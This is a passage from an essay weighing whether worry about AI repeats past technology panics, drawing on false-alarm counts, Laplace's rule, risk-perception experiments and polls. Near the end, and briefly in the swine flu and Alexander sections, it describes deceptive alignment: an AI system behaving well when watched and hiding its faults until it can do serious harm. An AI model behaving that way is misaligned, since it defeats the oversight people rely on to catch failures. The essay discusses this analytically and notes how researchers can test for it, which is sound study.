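Four out of 88 (less than 5%) is not the rate at which alarms turn out to be false, because every case on the list had already been called a false alarm and nobody knows how many alarms there were altogether. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they cannot really know this because they never counted missed warnings by the same method. Their work better supports the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation have weaker examples than they think.

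Even this is open to dispute. The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomes the idea of counting but objects that the researchers labeled many very uncertain risks as real. He says they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as how much contaminated soil a child might swallow, as facts. The list gives him some support, since it classes monosodium glutamate, a flavor enhancer, as a real risk, though the FDA regards it as generally safe.

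The tests also make it hard to establish that an alarm was false, because proving that something is harmless is difficult. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had judged only one substance "probably not carcinogenic to humans." They therefore left 32 cases undecided, some of which may later be reclassified. For example, they thought it was too early to declare mobile phones harmless. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer in a review commissioned by the World Health Organization.

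Their rule that a government must have acted excludes other mistakes. For example, many British parents refused the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. The warning was unfounded, but the case doesn't count because no health agency restricted the vaccine. Even if all eleven alarms on which no government acted were equally baseless, the settled cases would include 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. That is less lopsided than four against 28, but it still doesn't suggest that alarms are usually wrong.

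Nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, which critics of cultural pessimism often cite, are both on the list. Hansen and Tickner leave genetically modified organisms undecided. They say that critics of nuclear regulation consider only accidents and radiation, overlooking waste and cost, and that the American halt in construction was never official policy. Their argument is unconvincing because federal rules multiplied in the 1970s and caused part of the cost. Counting cases also gives the saccharin label the same weight as decades of smoke from coal plants, so it is a poor measure of how much damage false alarms have done.

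### Panics about radio, comic books and the Walkman

Old newspapers give the opposite impression. The project Pessimists Archive collects clippings about past fears of new technology, some of them sent in by readers. Its creators believe that looking back at these fears is the best antidote to fear of the new, and its sponsors support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress." Popular articles in its newsletter describe campaigns against the Walkman and the beeper, and a hundred years of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs.

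Marc Andreessen relied on this collection in a June 2023 essay on AI for his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that the clippings make the pattern "vividly clear." He conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. He objected that panic inflates a concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. His argument against extinction risk does not use the historical record. It rests on his view that AI is software with no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

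In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues more bluntly that fear of AI is the latest in a long series of panics, all of them mistaken. His examples include predictions of famine in the 1960s and a warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. He counters that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years, so the 2019 warning hardly counts as a false alarm. The famine forecasts did fail, though partly because plant breeders and farmers greatly increased harvests.

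The psychologist Amy Orben has studied why such fears keep coming back. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle named after Sisyphus, the Greek king whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. "Technology panic" usually means public alarm that is out of proportion to the harm, but Orben uses the term for any period of intense public worry about a technology, justified or not.

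The cycle begins when a new technology takes up much of people's time, especially children's, and adults blame it for whatever already worries them about the young. Americans owned about 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared many of them to alcoholics.

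Politicians then take up the cause, because they gain by standing up for children and a new gadget is easier to confront than poverty or bad schools. But they leave it to scientists to find out what is wrong and what would help. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictions on them, but teenagers remained aggressive.

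In the third stage, researchers start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory of how such technologies affect people and so can't build on what others learned about the previous one. They ask again whether the new technology is addictive and whether it makes children violent or lonely. At first they treat all children and all uses alike, and only later do they ask which uses cause trouble, and for which children. In the fourth stage, the public begins to worry about something newer before researchers have useful answers, and the cycle starts again.

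Orben's account doesn't show that these alarms were all false. She says that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases; people moved on. A forgotten alarm may have been false, or the harm may have been real and people got used to it. She thinks that extreme precaution can block useful technology, but she doesn't recommend waiting for proof either. She cites the writer David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too heavily to change it easily. She suspects that policy on new technology will always be something of a gamble.

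These collections conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different harms. Hansen and Tickner mostly count chemicals, drugs and pollution, which damage bodies in ways that researchers can eventually measure. Pessimists Archive and Orben mostly cover fears about morals, attention and childhood, where it is hard to say what would prove an alarm right. The collections also choose cases differently. Clippings get into an archive of needless fears because they look silly now, so a newspaper warning about leaded gasoline would be left out. Nobody seems to keep a matching archive of failed promises, though it could include the official forecast that reactors would supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000. If old clippings are a reason to distrust alarms about new technology, failed forecasts like this one are a reason to distrust optimistic predictions too.

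The most serious warnings about AI don't fit well in either kind of collection. They concern physical harm, like the warnings about chemicals, but so far there are no victims to count.

### Who is raising the alarm about AI

In 1972, the sociologist Stanley Cohen described how a moral panic usually develops. The press exaggerates a minor incident, and politicians and other respectable people condemn a group that already has little power. Experts propose remedies, and the laws that follow often outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that alarm about AI departs from this pattern in two ways.

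Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm about AI differs from a classic moral panic in two ways. First, the outsiders in Cohen's account condemn something they have no part in, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix think the main people warning of catastrophe from AI are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it. Second, a classic panic stigmatizes real people, but this one is aimed at an imaginary, almost all-powerful version of a commercial product. In their view, the companies benefit from both differences, because warning that a product could end civilization also advertises how powerful it is. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to the electricity and water that data centers use, and to the people whose work the companies took without asking.

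The point about motives is fair, and Andreessen, who disagrees with them about almost everything else, makes a version of it. He compares campaigners for AI rules to the supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s, who included both sincere Baptists and bootleggers who wanted to profit from the ban. Large AI companies may likewise welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a warning can be both profitable and true. The chemical company DuPont, which had substitutes for CFCs to sell, came to support the ozone treaty, and CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer.

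People other than company executives also warn about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention that some of the field's most revered researchers have done so, and that thousands of people have signed open letters. Alan Turing, who had no product to sell, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The target is imaginary in the sense that nobody has built a system that could take over the world. But AI systems that solve famous mathematical problems already exist, and calling the danger fictional doesn't settle the disagreement over whether much more powerful ones will follow.

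If Luccioni and LaCroix are right about these differences, the history of radio and comic books is a weaker guide to AI than Andreessen supposes. Tobacco and lead companies denied that their products were dangerous, and Hansen and Tickner describe industries that hired scientists to create doubt about real risks. It is new for an industry to warn the public about its own product, so there are very few past cases to show how often such warnings are sound.

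### Fifty false alarms and the fifty-first

People who make the pattern argument rarely say how much the record should change anyone's mind. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) discuss one kind of alarm, the fear that a new tool will weaken people's minds. Socrates warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful, and others later had similar worries about printing, the telephone and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think that so many failed predictions should lower the probability we give to the next one, but they don't say by how much.

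A simple calculation gives a number. Suppose that fifty alarms about new technologies have all turned out to be false, and that someone now raises a fifty-first. Let *p* be the unknown share of such alarms that are true. Before looking at the record, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of seeing fifty false alarms in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is tiny unless *p* is close to zero, so the record makes small values of *p* much more plausible than large ones. Now average *p* over all its possible values, weighting each value by how well it fits the record:

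∫ *p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ d*p* = 1/2,652 ÷ 1/51 = 1/52

The chance that the fifty-first alarm is true is therefore 1/52, or about 2%. This calculation uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. After *n* alarms, of which *s* were true, the chance that the next one is true is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if one had seen one extra true alarm and one extra false one beforehand.

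The result depends much more on whether the record is complete than on the assumption that every value of *p* was equally likely at the start. Another common starting point gives about 1% instead of 2%, but if the collector overlooked ten alarms that were true, the right answer is 11/62, or about 18%. An archive of needless fears excludes such alarms by design, so nobody can use it for this calculation, however large it is.

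The rule also assumes that the alarms are separate pieces of evidence. Someone who warns every day in March that the ice on a lake may no longer hold a skater will be wrong until the ice thins enough, but her earlier mistakes are no reason to go skating in April. A century of warnings that machines will soon do all the work may be fifty separate false alarms, or one prediction that people keep making too early. If the fifty alarms amount to only five separate ones, the chance that the next one is right rises to 1/7.

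Someone must also judge which alarms were true. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. His series therefore contains one sound warning, even though the feared war never happened. Adding it to the fifty gives 2/53, or almost 4%. Socrates's warning about writing is harder to classify. He was partly right about the effect, since people who can write things down probably memorize less than the reciters of ancient epics did, but hardly anyone thinks this loss outweighs the benefits of writing.

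The most important assumption is that the new alarm is of the same kind as the old ones. Someone who makes the exception argument rejects this assumption, so they can accept every verdict on the fifty earlier alarms, and the arithmetic too, and still reject the 2%. Kallel and El Louadi admit that the present alarm may differ from the others, because writing and printing stored or spread the results of human thought, while AI can do the reasoning itself.

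A little doubt about this assumption is enough to change the answer. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI belongs with the earlier technologies, and puts the chance of disaster at 2% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. (The 90% and 20% are invented.) The overall chance is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or almost 4%, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that AI is different. So the historical record can reassure us only as far as we are confident that it applies to AI, and we can't get that confidence from the record itself.

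But the exception argument doesn't support a high estimate either. If AI is in a class of its own, there are no past cases, and the rule gives 1/2. That figure is only the rule's starting assumption, not evidence that AI has an even chance of killing everyone. A better estimate has to come from facts about AI.

The record of alarms about extinction is also bound to look reassuring, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The record is better evidence about smaller disasters. No technological accident has ever killed a tenth of humanity, and we would know if one had, because most people would have survived. This is some evidence against dangers that grow in stages, but much weaker evidence against a danger that comes without a smaller warning first.

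### Which cases AI belongs with

The same rule gives 19/33, or 58%, when applied to Mazur's 31 alarms. The estimate is higher than the earlier 2% only because the cases are different.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023) that "technology" is far too broad a class. She borrows the idea of a bucket error from the writer Anna Salamon, whose example is a little girl who cries over a misspelled word because she thinks it means she can't be a writer. The girl has put two separate things, spelling and being a writer, into one mental bucket. Elmore thinks people do the same with technology. A plow, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technology, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict which of them will do harm.

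Elmore acknowledges that this counts against the pessimist as much as the optimist. But she thinks optimists also cheat a little by leaving out nuclear and chemical weapons when they describe how well new technology has turned out. She writes that AI could just as accurately be called a weapon or an "alien mind." To predict what AI systems will be able to do, she would compare them with other machine-learning models and perhaps with the brains of mammals. Matthew Yglesias (2026) also rejects the broad rule, though he is much less worried about technology in general. In *Technological progress isn't always good*, he agrees that the Luddites, who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, were wrong, but he doesn't think this makes a universal law.

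Elmore's alternatives also have problems. There are no past cases of alien minds, so that class can't help us predict anything. There are many weapons, but their makers design them to do harm, while most AI companies are trying to sell something useful. A narrower class may fit better, but it also contains fewer cases and gives the person choosing it more freedom to get the answer they want. "AI" may be too broad as well. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that people use the word for chatbots, weather models, killer robots and systems that don't exist yet, and that what is true of one is often false of another. For example, a sound warning about future systems with their own aims would not be a reason to fear a weather model.

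In his reply to Elmore, Matthew Barnett agreed with most of this. He accepted that nobody can deduce that AI will be good from the premise that technology is good. But he thought it reasonable to presume that AI will be good, as long as enough evidence could override the presumption. He compared this to his belief that lying is bad. He knew of exceptions, but he used the rule as a reminder to ask for strong evidence when he was tempted to think he had found one. He also suspected that a large share of people are too pessimistic about new technology, and that this affects how they judge AI. He had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default.

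Elmore and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Barnett also thinks the existential risk from AI is far too high, and he supports safety research and careful regulation. He presumes that AI will probably turn out well, but a technology can be very likely to turn out well and still carry a risk that nobody should accept. Most people would not board a flight with a 90% chance of arriving safely. The good record of past technology supports Barnett's guess that AI will probably be beneficial, but it helps much less in deciding whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

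Barnett and Elmore disagree about who has the burden of proof. Barnett thinks people who consider AI an exception must supply the evidence, and that the presumption stands until they do. Elmore wants everyone to reason directly about what a more intelligent entity could do to us, without worrying that people with similar fears in the past later looked foolish. Barnett's approach seems better for most inventions, because the presumption is usually right and people can correct their mistakes. It is less safe when a disaster might be the first decisive evidence that the presumption is wrong.

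In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends judging a project by its details. He imagines that Osama bin Laden is starting a laboratory to make a supervirus, and that bin Laden objects to any interference because exaggerated fear of progress has killed more people than progress has. Alexander writes that you could answer, "yes, but you are Osama bin Laden, and this is a supervirus lab." On this view, a company should not escape scrutiny just because its work can be classed with mostly harmless things. The example is persuasive because everyone already agrees about bin Laden and superviruses, but people disagree about the facts that are supposed to make AI special, such as the possibility that a faulty system would hide its faults until it could do the most damage.

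Alexander then objects to his own argument that the opponents of every technology may have had some story about why the one they opposed was a special case. He takes this objection seriously enough to look for another argument, about how much anyone should stake on a single bet, which he says is closer to his real reason for worrying.

The history of radio shows that he was right to be uneasy. Orben quotes the director of the Child Study Association of America, who said in 1935 that radio was unlike every earlier threat to children because "no locks will keep this intruder out." Her reason was specific, and sound did come into the home in a new way, but this mattered much less than she thought. Experts can make the same mistake. In 1976, three separate theories about the timing of flu epidemics all suggested that swine flu would return, and the scientists who met President Ford voted unanimously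 to vaccinate.

But the swine flu case also shows how people can check an alarm before they know the outcome. British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, and four of them developed only minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The officials in charge knew about at least the British results, and they went ahead. Andreessen asks of the warnings about AI, "What is the testable hypothesis?" It is a good question, and some of the warnings can be tested. For example, if people worry that an AI system will behave well when watched and differently when not, researchers can set up both situations and compare what it does.

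## Experiments and surveys on where distrust of AI comes from

Old newspaper clippings show that people distrusted the radio and the Walkman, but not why. Critics of cultural pessimism often suspect that people reflexively dislike whatever is new, and that AI is the latest example. Psychologists can test this by describing the same technology to two groups and changing only how new it seems. If people rate it lower when they think it is new, at least some of their distrust is unrelated to what the technology does.

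### Aerogel, before and after birth

Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies with 2,454 adults. In the first, participants read about aerogel, a very light, porous material that few people have heard of. Some read that it dated from fifteen years before their birth, and others that it dated from fifteen years after, so a person born in 1980 saw either 1965 or 1995. Everyone also read that aerogel was now in wide use, and then rated its effect on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive).

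People who thought aerogel was invented before they were born rated it higher than people who thought it was newer. The two groups' average ratings differed by about a quarter of a point, an effect size of 0.25 standard deviations. In Nautilus' *Why are people biased against new technology?* (2022), Fisher attributes this to people assuming that technology from before their birth is just part of how the world works.

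In *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (2025), Sarah Wu of Stanford University followed the original procedure with 396 people but found a much smaller gap. Participants who thought aerogel predated them rated it 1.15 on average, and those who thought it came later rated it 1.04. The difference is in the direction Smiley and Fisher predicted, but the effect size is only 0.10. If the date made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about a third of the time (p = .327). Leaving out people who already knew about aerogel, or who got the date wrong afterwards, hardly changed the result.

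Wu's result doesn't refute the original. Her 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30, which includes both zero and 0.25, and a study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.25 about three times in ten. The two studies were almost the same size, so the simplest way to combine them is to average their results, which gives about 0.17. Even that may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a first study that finds an effect. Both groups in both studies also liked aerogel on the whole, so thinking it was new made people slightly less enthusiastic at most, rather than alarmed.

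Smiley and Fisher's other three studies asked about real inventions, and Wu did not repeat them. Klement's *Good old times, innovation edition* describes one in which 804 Americans rated inventions such as the microwave oven, the disposable camera and the Xbox 360 game console. The older people had been when an invention appeared, the lower they rated it. This result is harder to interpret than that of the aerogel experiment, because the inventions that reach someone late in life are also the more recent ones, and the Xbox may have done less for society than the microwave oven.

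### Things people did not grow up with

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, looked for a similar pattern in fears about children. In December 2019 they asked 1,500 American adults which of 24 things, from jazz to social media, were contributing to a decline in the young. About 73% blamed social media, 54% smartphones and 31% television, but only 5% blamed radio and 2% novels, both of which had alarmed earlier generations.

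Protzko and Schooler also asked which of these things people had experienced while growing up. Across the list, people were 56% more likely to blame something they had not grown up with. Part of the gap arises because things like smartphones are both recent and widely unpopular. When the researchers adjusted for how people in general saw each item, the gap shrank from about nine percentage points to four. It stayed at four when they adjusted for age.

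However, people blamed some recent technologies much more often than others. About 41% blamed nicotine vaporizers, but only 8% blamed autocorrect and 3% word processors. Protzko and Schooler make no claim about which of these things are harmful, and the people who worried about nicotine may well have been right. The researchers also told participants that children appeared to be in decline before asking for the causes, so the results don't show how many would have worried without the prompt.

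Every adult can remember a time before ChatGPT, so both accounts predict that adults of all ages will distrust AI a little. They also suggest that young adults, who encountered it earliest in life, should distrust it least, a pattern we can check for in polls.

### Dread and the unknown

Newness is one of several things that make a technology frightening. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate the risks of thirty activities and technologies on nine scales. Four scales measured whether the risk was new, whether the harm was delayed, and how well scientists and the people exposed to the risk understood it. The other five measured whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, whether they dreaded it, whether it killed many people at once, and whether an accident was likely to be fatal.

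Ratings on several of these scales rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce the nine scales to two dimensions, dread and what they called unknown risk, which was roughly unfamiliarity. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) argued that even well-intended policies may fail if officials don't understand how people think about hazards.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online. One group rated each item's benefits to society, and another rated the risk of dying from it. Participants gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a 40 meant four times as much benefit or risk.

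| | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 26 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 |
| Pesticides | 32 | 31 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 |

The order of the risks had barely changed since 1978, and dread now influenced it more. People ranked nuclear power second, above smoking, which kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. They still saw nuclear power as useful, rating its benefits almost as highly as those of cars. The sample was small, but that doesn't explain such a large mistake about smoking.

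AI probably scores high on both dimensions because it is new, its worst effects may come late, nobody can easily opt out of it, and the gravest warnings are about everyone dying at once. So people would probably fear it even if it were harmless. But some of these ratings could be accurate. If scientists don't understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, people who rate its risks as unknown to science are right. Researchers who worry about AI give much the same reasons, so a high dread score doesn't show whether the fear is sensible.

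There is little good data on where AI falls on these scales compared with other technologies. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, added nine hazards tied to newer concerns, such as global warming and fake news online. Dread and unfamiliarity still described the average ratings of their 382 participants, but fitted individuals' ratings only modestly well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used three sets of survey data on how Americans saw Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine rating scales did not always sort into the same two groups. The method seems better at describing how a population ranks hazards than at explaining why one person fears a particular hazard.

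Other researchers have used similar ratings to compare uses of AI with each other. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a German study in which people's overall judgment of an AI application depended more on how useful they thought it was than on how risky. This complicates the idea that fear drives distrust of AI, because some people may just not see what they would gain from it. But people also tend to rate technologies they find useful as safer, including AI, so the two judgments are hard to separate.

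### Hiding the word "nuclear"

UC San Diego's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits Its Use* describes an experiment that measured how much dread adds to a known risk. Ahmed Abdulla, Parth Vaishnav and colleagues asked more than 1,200 Americans to choose a mix of power sources that would cut carbon emissions. Half of them saw the names of the sources, and the other half saw only the risks of each one.

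People chose more nuclear power when they could not see its name, according to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*. Naked Capitalism's *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* (2019) puts the difference at the equivalent of 40 more reactors. This result supports critics of cultural pessimism better than the aerogel study does, because the name "nuclear" put people off a source whose stated risks they would otherwise have accepted. It doesn't prove that they were irrational, since the name may have reminded some of them of waste or weapons, and others may have distrusted the official risk figures.

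Researchers could run the same experiment on some uses of AI. For example, they could describe two ways of reading X-rays and give the error rate of each, without saying which one used a machine. They could not do this for existential catastrophe, because people disagree about how likely it is.

### Data centers and reactors

In March 2026 the polling company Gallup compared attitudes to AI and nuclear power more directly. It asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area, with wording that matched its long-running question about nuclear plants. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents opposed a data center, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Those strongly opposed to a data center made up 48% of all respondents. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

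Opposition to data centers does not by itself show that Americans dread AI more than nuclear power. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

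Most of these objections would apply to any large building that used as much power and water, and they resemble neighbors' objections to new housing. They also fit the critics' complaint that people block construction that largely benefits others. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs, and few people in either group talked about how AI might help or harm them. The 71% is therefore poor evidence of how many people think AI is dangerous, and the opponents' reasons are no grounds for dismissing those who do.

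The answers also show that data center opponents have noticed how much electricity and water AI uses, though Luccioni and LaCroix think that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from both. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether such warnings distract people from AI's present harms in general. They found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to those harms.

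### Who is worried about AI

In a broader poll about AI itself, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, published the figures in August 2026, as TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports.

The aerogel studies allow a rough guess at how much of the concern about AI comes from a preference for older things. Suppose feelings about AI follow a bell curve, and would improve as much as feelings about aerogel did if people thought the technology existed before they were born. The 52% would then fall to about 42% with Smiley and Fisher's effect of 0.25, or to 48% with Wu's 0.10. The bias may well be stronger for AI than for an obscure material, but nobody seems to have measured it. On the existing evidence, most of the concern needs some other explanation.

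Survey results by age also count against the unfamiliarity account. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, finds that concern is rising among young adults, who fear for their jobs. In December, Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, added that young adults were also driving a rise in worries about the environment and education. Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in opposition to data centers. Young adults' concern has grown as they have had more time to get used to AI. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, we would expect their concern to fall over time, even though twenty-year-olds remember life before chatbots.

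Knowing more about AI does not seem to reassure people either. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans by the group Clearer Thinking in October 2025. It asked about sixteen possible harms, from job losses to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Neither age nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted how worried people were. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more worried, but all the personal traits in the survey together explained only 8% of the differences in worry.

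However, people who worried about one of the sixteen harms tended to worry about the others, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Critics could take this as a sign that people have a vague bad feeling about AI and apply it to whatever harm the pollster mentions. The pattern could also be sensible, because anyone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to expect more job losses, more convincing scams and more surveillance. Some people also give higher answers on any questionnaire.

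People distinguish between uses of AI. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI in administrative and medical work if a human reviewed it. They were most willing to let AI translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims. These answers look more like a judgment about who should make important decisions than a dislike of anything new.

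Attitudes also vary widely between countries. In a King's College London poll reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 48% of the British public would rather avoid AI, 24% thought it was positive for humanity, and 39% disagreed that it was. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. We would not expect such a gap if people everywhere simply disliked new things. It may partly reflect what people want from the workers AI would replace. Dong and Conway surveyed 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and religious workers. They could predict differences between countries from the qualities people there thought each job required and how far they thought AI could have them.

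Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, although critics of cultural pessimism say the culture had already turned against technology by then. In earlier years, a common complaint was that AI wasn't making enough progress. Over the whole period, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of it more than tripled. The data on loss of control fit the idea that people began to fear AI as it began to work, but they are thin (231 mentions in thirty years).

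Experts are much more positive about AI than the public. In a Pew survey from April 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw lower risks and greater usefulness than the public, and gave risk less weight in their overall judgment. The critics usually explain such a gap by saying that the public knows less. AI experts do know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and many of them would lose money or status if governments restricted it. A minority of experts also think catastrophe is a serious possibility, and unfamiliarity is a poor explanation of their fears because some of them built the systems.

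### Whether the same people oppose nuclear power

The pattern argument would be much stronger if the people who fear AI were also the ones who oppose nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops, because that would suggest they are applying a general distrust of technology to AI. Data on this are very scarce because pollsters rarely publish how the same respondents feel about all three.

Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose a local data center and 53% oppose a local nuclear plant. Between 24% and 53% must therefore oppose both, and at least 18% must oppose the data center but not the nuclear plant. General hostility to technology can't explain the views of that second group, though it might explain the views of many who oppose both.

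Research on other technologies has had mixed results. *Evaluating Factors Explaining U.S. Consumers’ Behavioral Intentions toward Irradiated Ground Beef* describes a personality trait called food technology neophobia. People with more of this trait have a lower opinion of several unrelated methods of making food, including nanotechnology. *Modeling antecedent factors involved in behavioral intention towards technology application* reports that people with a negative attitude to technology in general also tend to have a negative attitude to modified crops.

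On the other side, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* identified 105 people who strongly rejected genetic modification, of whom 92 neither strongly distrusted science nor strongly believed that scientists exaggerate. Most apparently objected to genetic modification in particular, although the survey did not ask whether they also disliked nuclear reactors. *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, an editorial on the ethics of genetics, likewise concludes that attitudes to genetic technologies depend on the technology and the setting. A general distrust of technology probably exists, but it seems to explain only part of what people think about any one technology.

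There is even less evidence about people who support AI safety work. No published survey seems to compare their views on nuclear power or genetically modified crops with those of the public. Collier and Mowshowitz both worry about AI and want more nuclear power, but a few examples don't show how common this combination is. If a survey found that most AI safety supporters favored nuclear power and modified crops more than the public does, it would be hard to attribute their worries about AI to a dislike of technology. They might still be biased in other ways, for example because their friends share the same fears.

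The public's motives are a poor guide to those of researchers. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian surveillance. Even if a fear of the unfamiliar explained all of these worries, that wouldn't show that it also explains why a researcher worries about misalignment.

### What a biased origin would mean

Even if future experiments show that most distrust of AI comes from dread and a dislike of new things, that would not show that AI is safe. A man who is terrified of all dogs will also be afraid of a vicious one. We learn little about the dog from his fear, since he would fear any dog, but his fear doesn't make a bite less likely.

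A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a bias against new technology weakens public worry as evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and a 90% chance that the public would be as worried as it is now if AI were dangerous. If there were only a 30% chance of this much worry about a safe technology, the public's worry should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. If people distrust nearly everything new, so that the chance is 80% even for a safe technology, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. Because the estimate still rises, the bias does not turn the public's worry into evidence of safety.

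The optimism of people who own shares in AI companies or have built careers on AI is also weak evidence, because they would probably expect good things from it whether or not it was dangerous.

A person's motives matter most when we have to take their word for something. If an engineer who hates new technology reports a crack in a bridge, other people can inspect the bridge.

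## Arguments that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

People who argue that AI is an exception want others to examine AI itself, whatever anyone's motives for fearing it. Societies got through earlier technological changes partly because people learned from accidents what to fix, and because new machines spread slowly enough for laws and habits to adjust. An operator could usually switch a machine off, and even terrible failures killed only some people. Each proposed difference between AI and earlier technologies would weaken at least one of these protections.

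### Whose lives are at stake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want to stop the race to build superintelligence. On the book's website, under the title *Are you anti-technology?*, they write that they publicly support nuclear energy, human challenge trials, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). They would let informed volunteers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They also approve of some technologies that hurt bystanders, and think industrialization left the world better off even though London's coal smoke gave many people lung cancer.

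They argue that AI is different because of its "scope." Gambling with your own life is different from gambling with the lives of your customers, bystanders, or the whole human species. As the coal example shows, they don't require consent from everyone a technology might hurt. They can accept some deaths if the survivors go on to enjoy the gains, but extinction would leave no one to enjoy them or to learn from the mistake.

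Earlier technologies already put as many people at risk as AI might. A nuclear war could kill much of humanity, and an engineered disease might kill more. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and that later versions killed even vaccinated mice. Some scientists now worry that a similar change could make human smallpox more lethal. These precedents support strict rules for any technology that is similarly dangerous.

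But scope is only a measure of how much we could lose, and we also need to know how likely the loss is. In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire, but their calculations convinced them that it would not. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI researchers understand their subject badly and that the odds of winning the gamble are "awful." Most of their critics reject those odds.

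### Faults that stay hidden

When a boiler bursts, people learn that it was faulty. An AI system might instead behave well until it had enough power to do serious harm, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. People could then no longer rely on small accidents to alert them to the risk of large ones.

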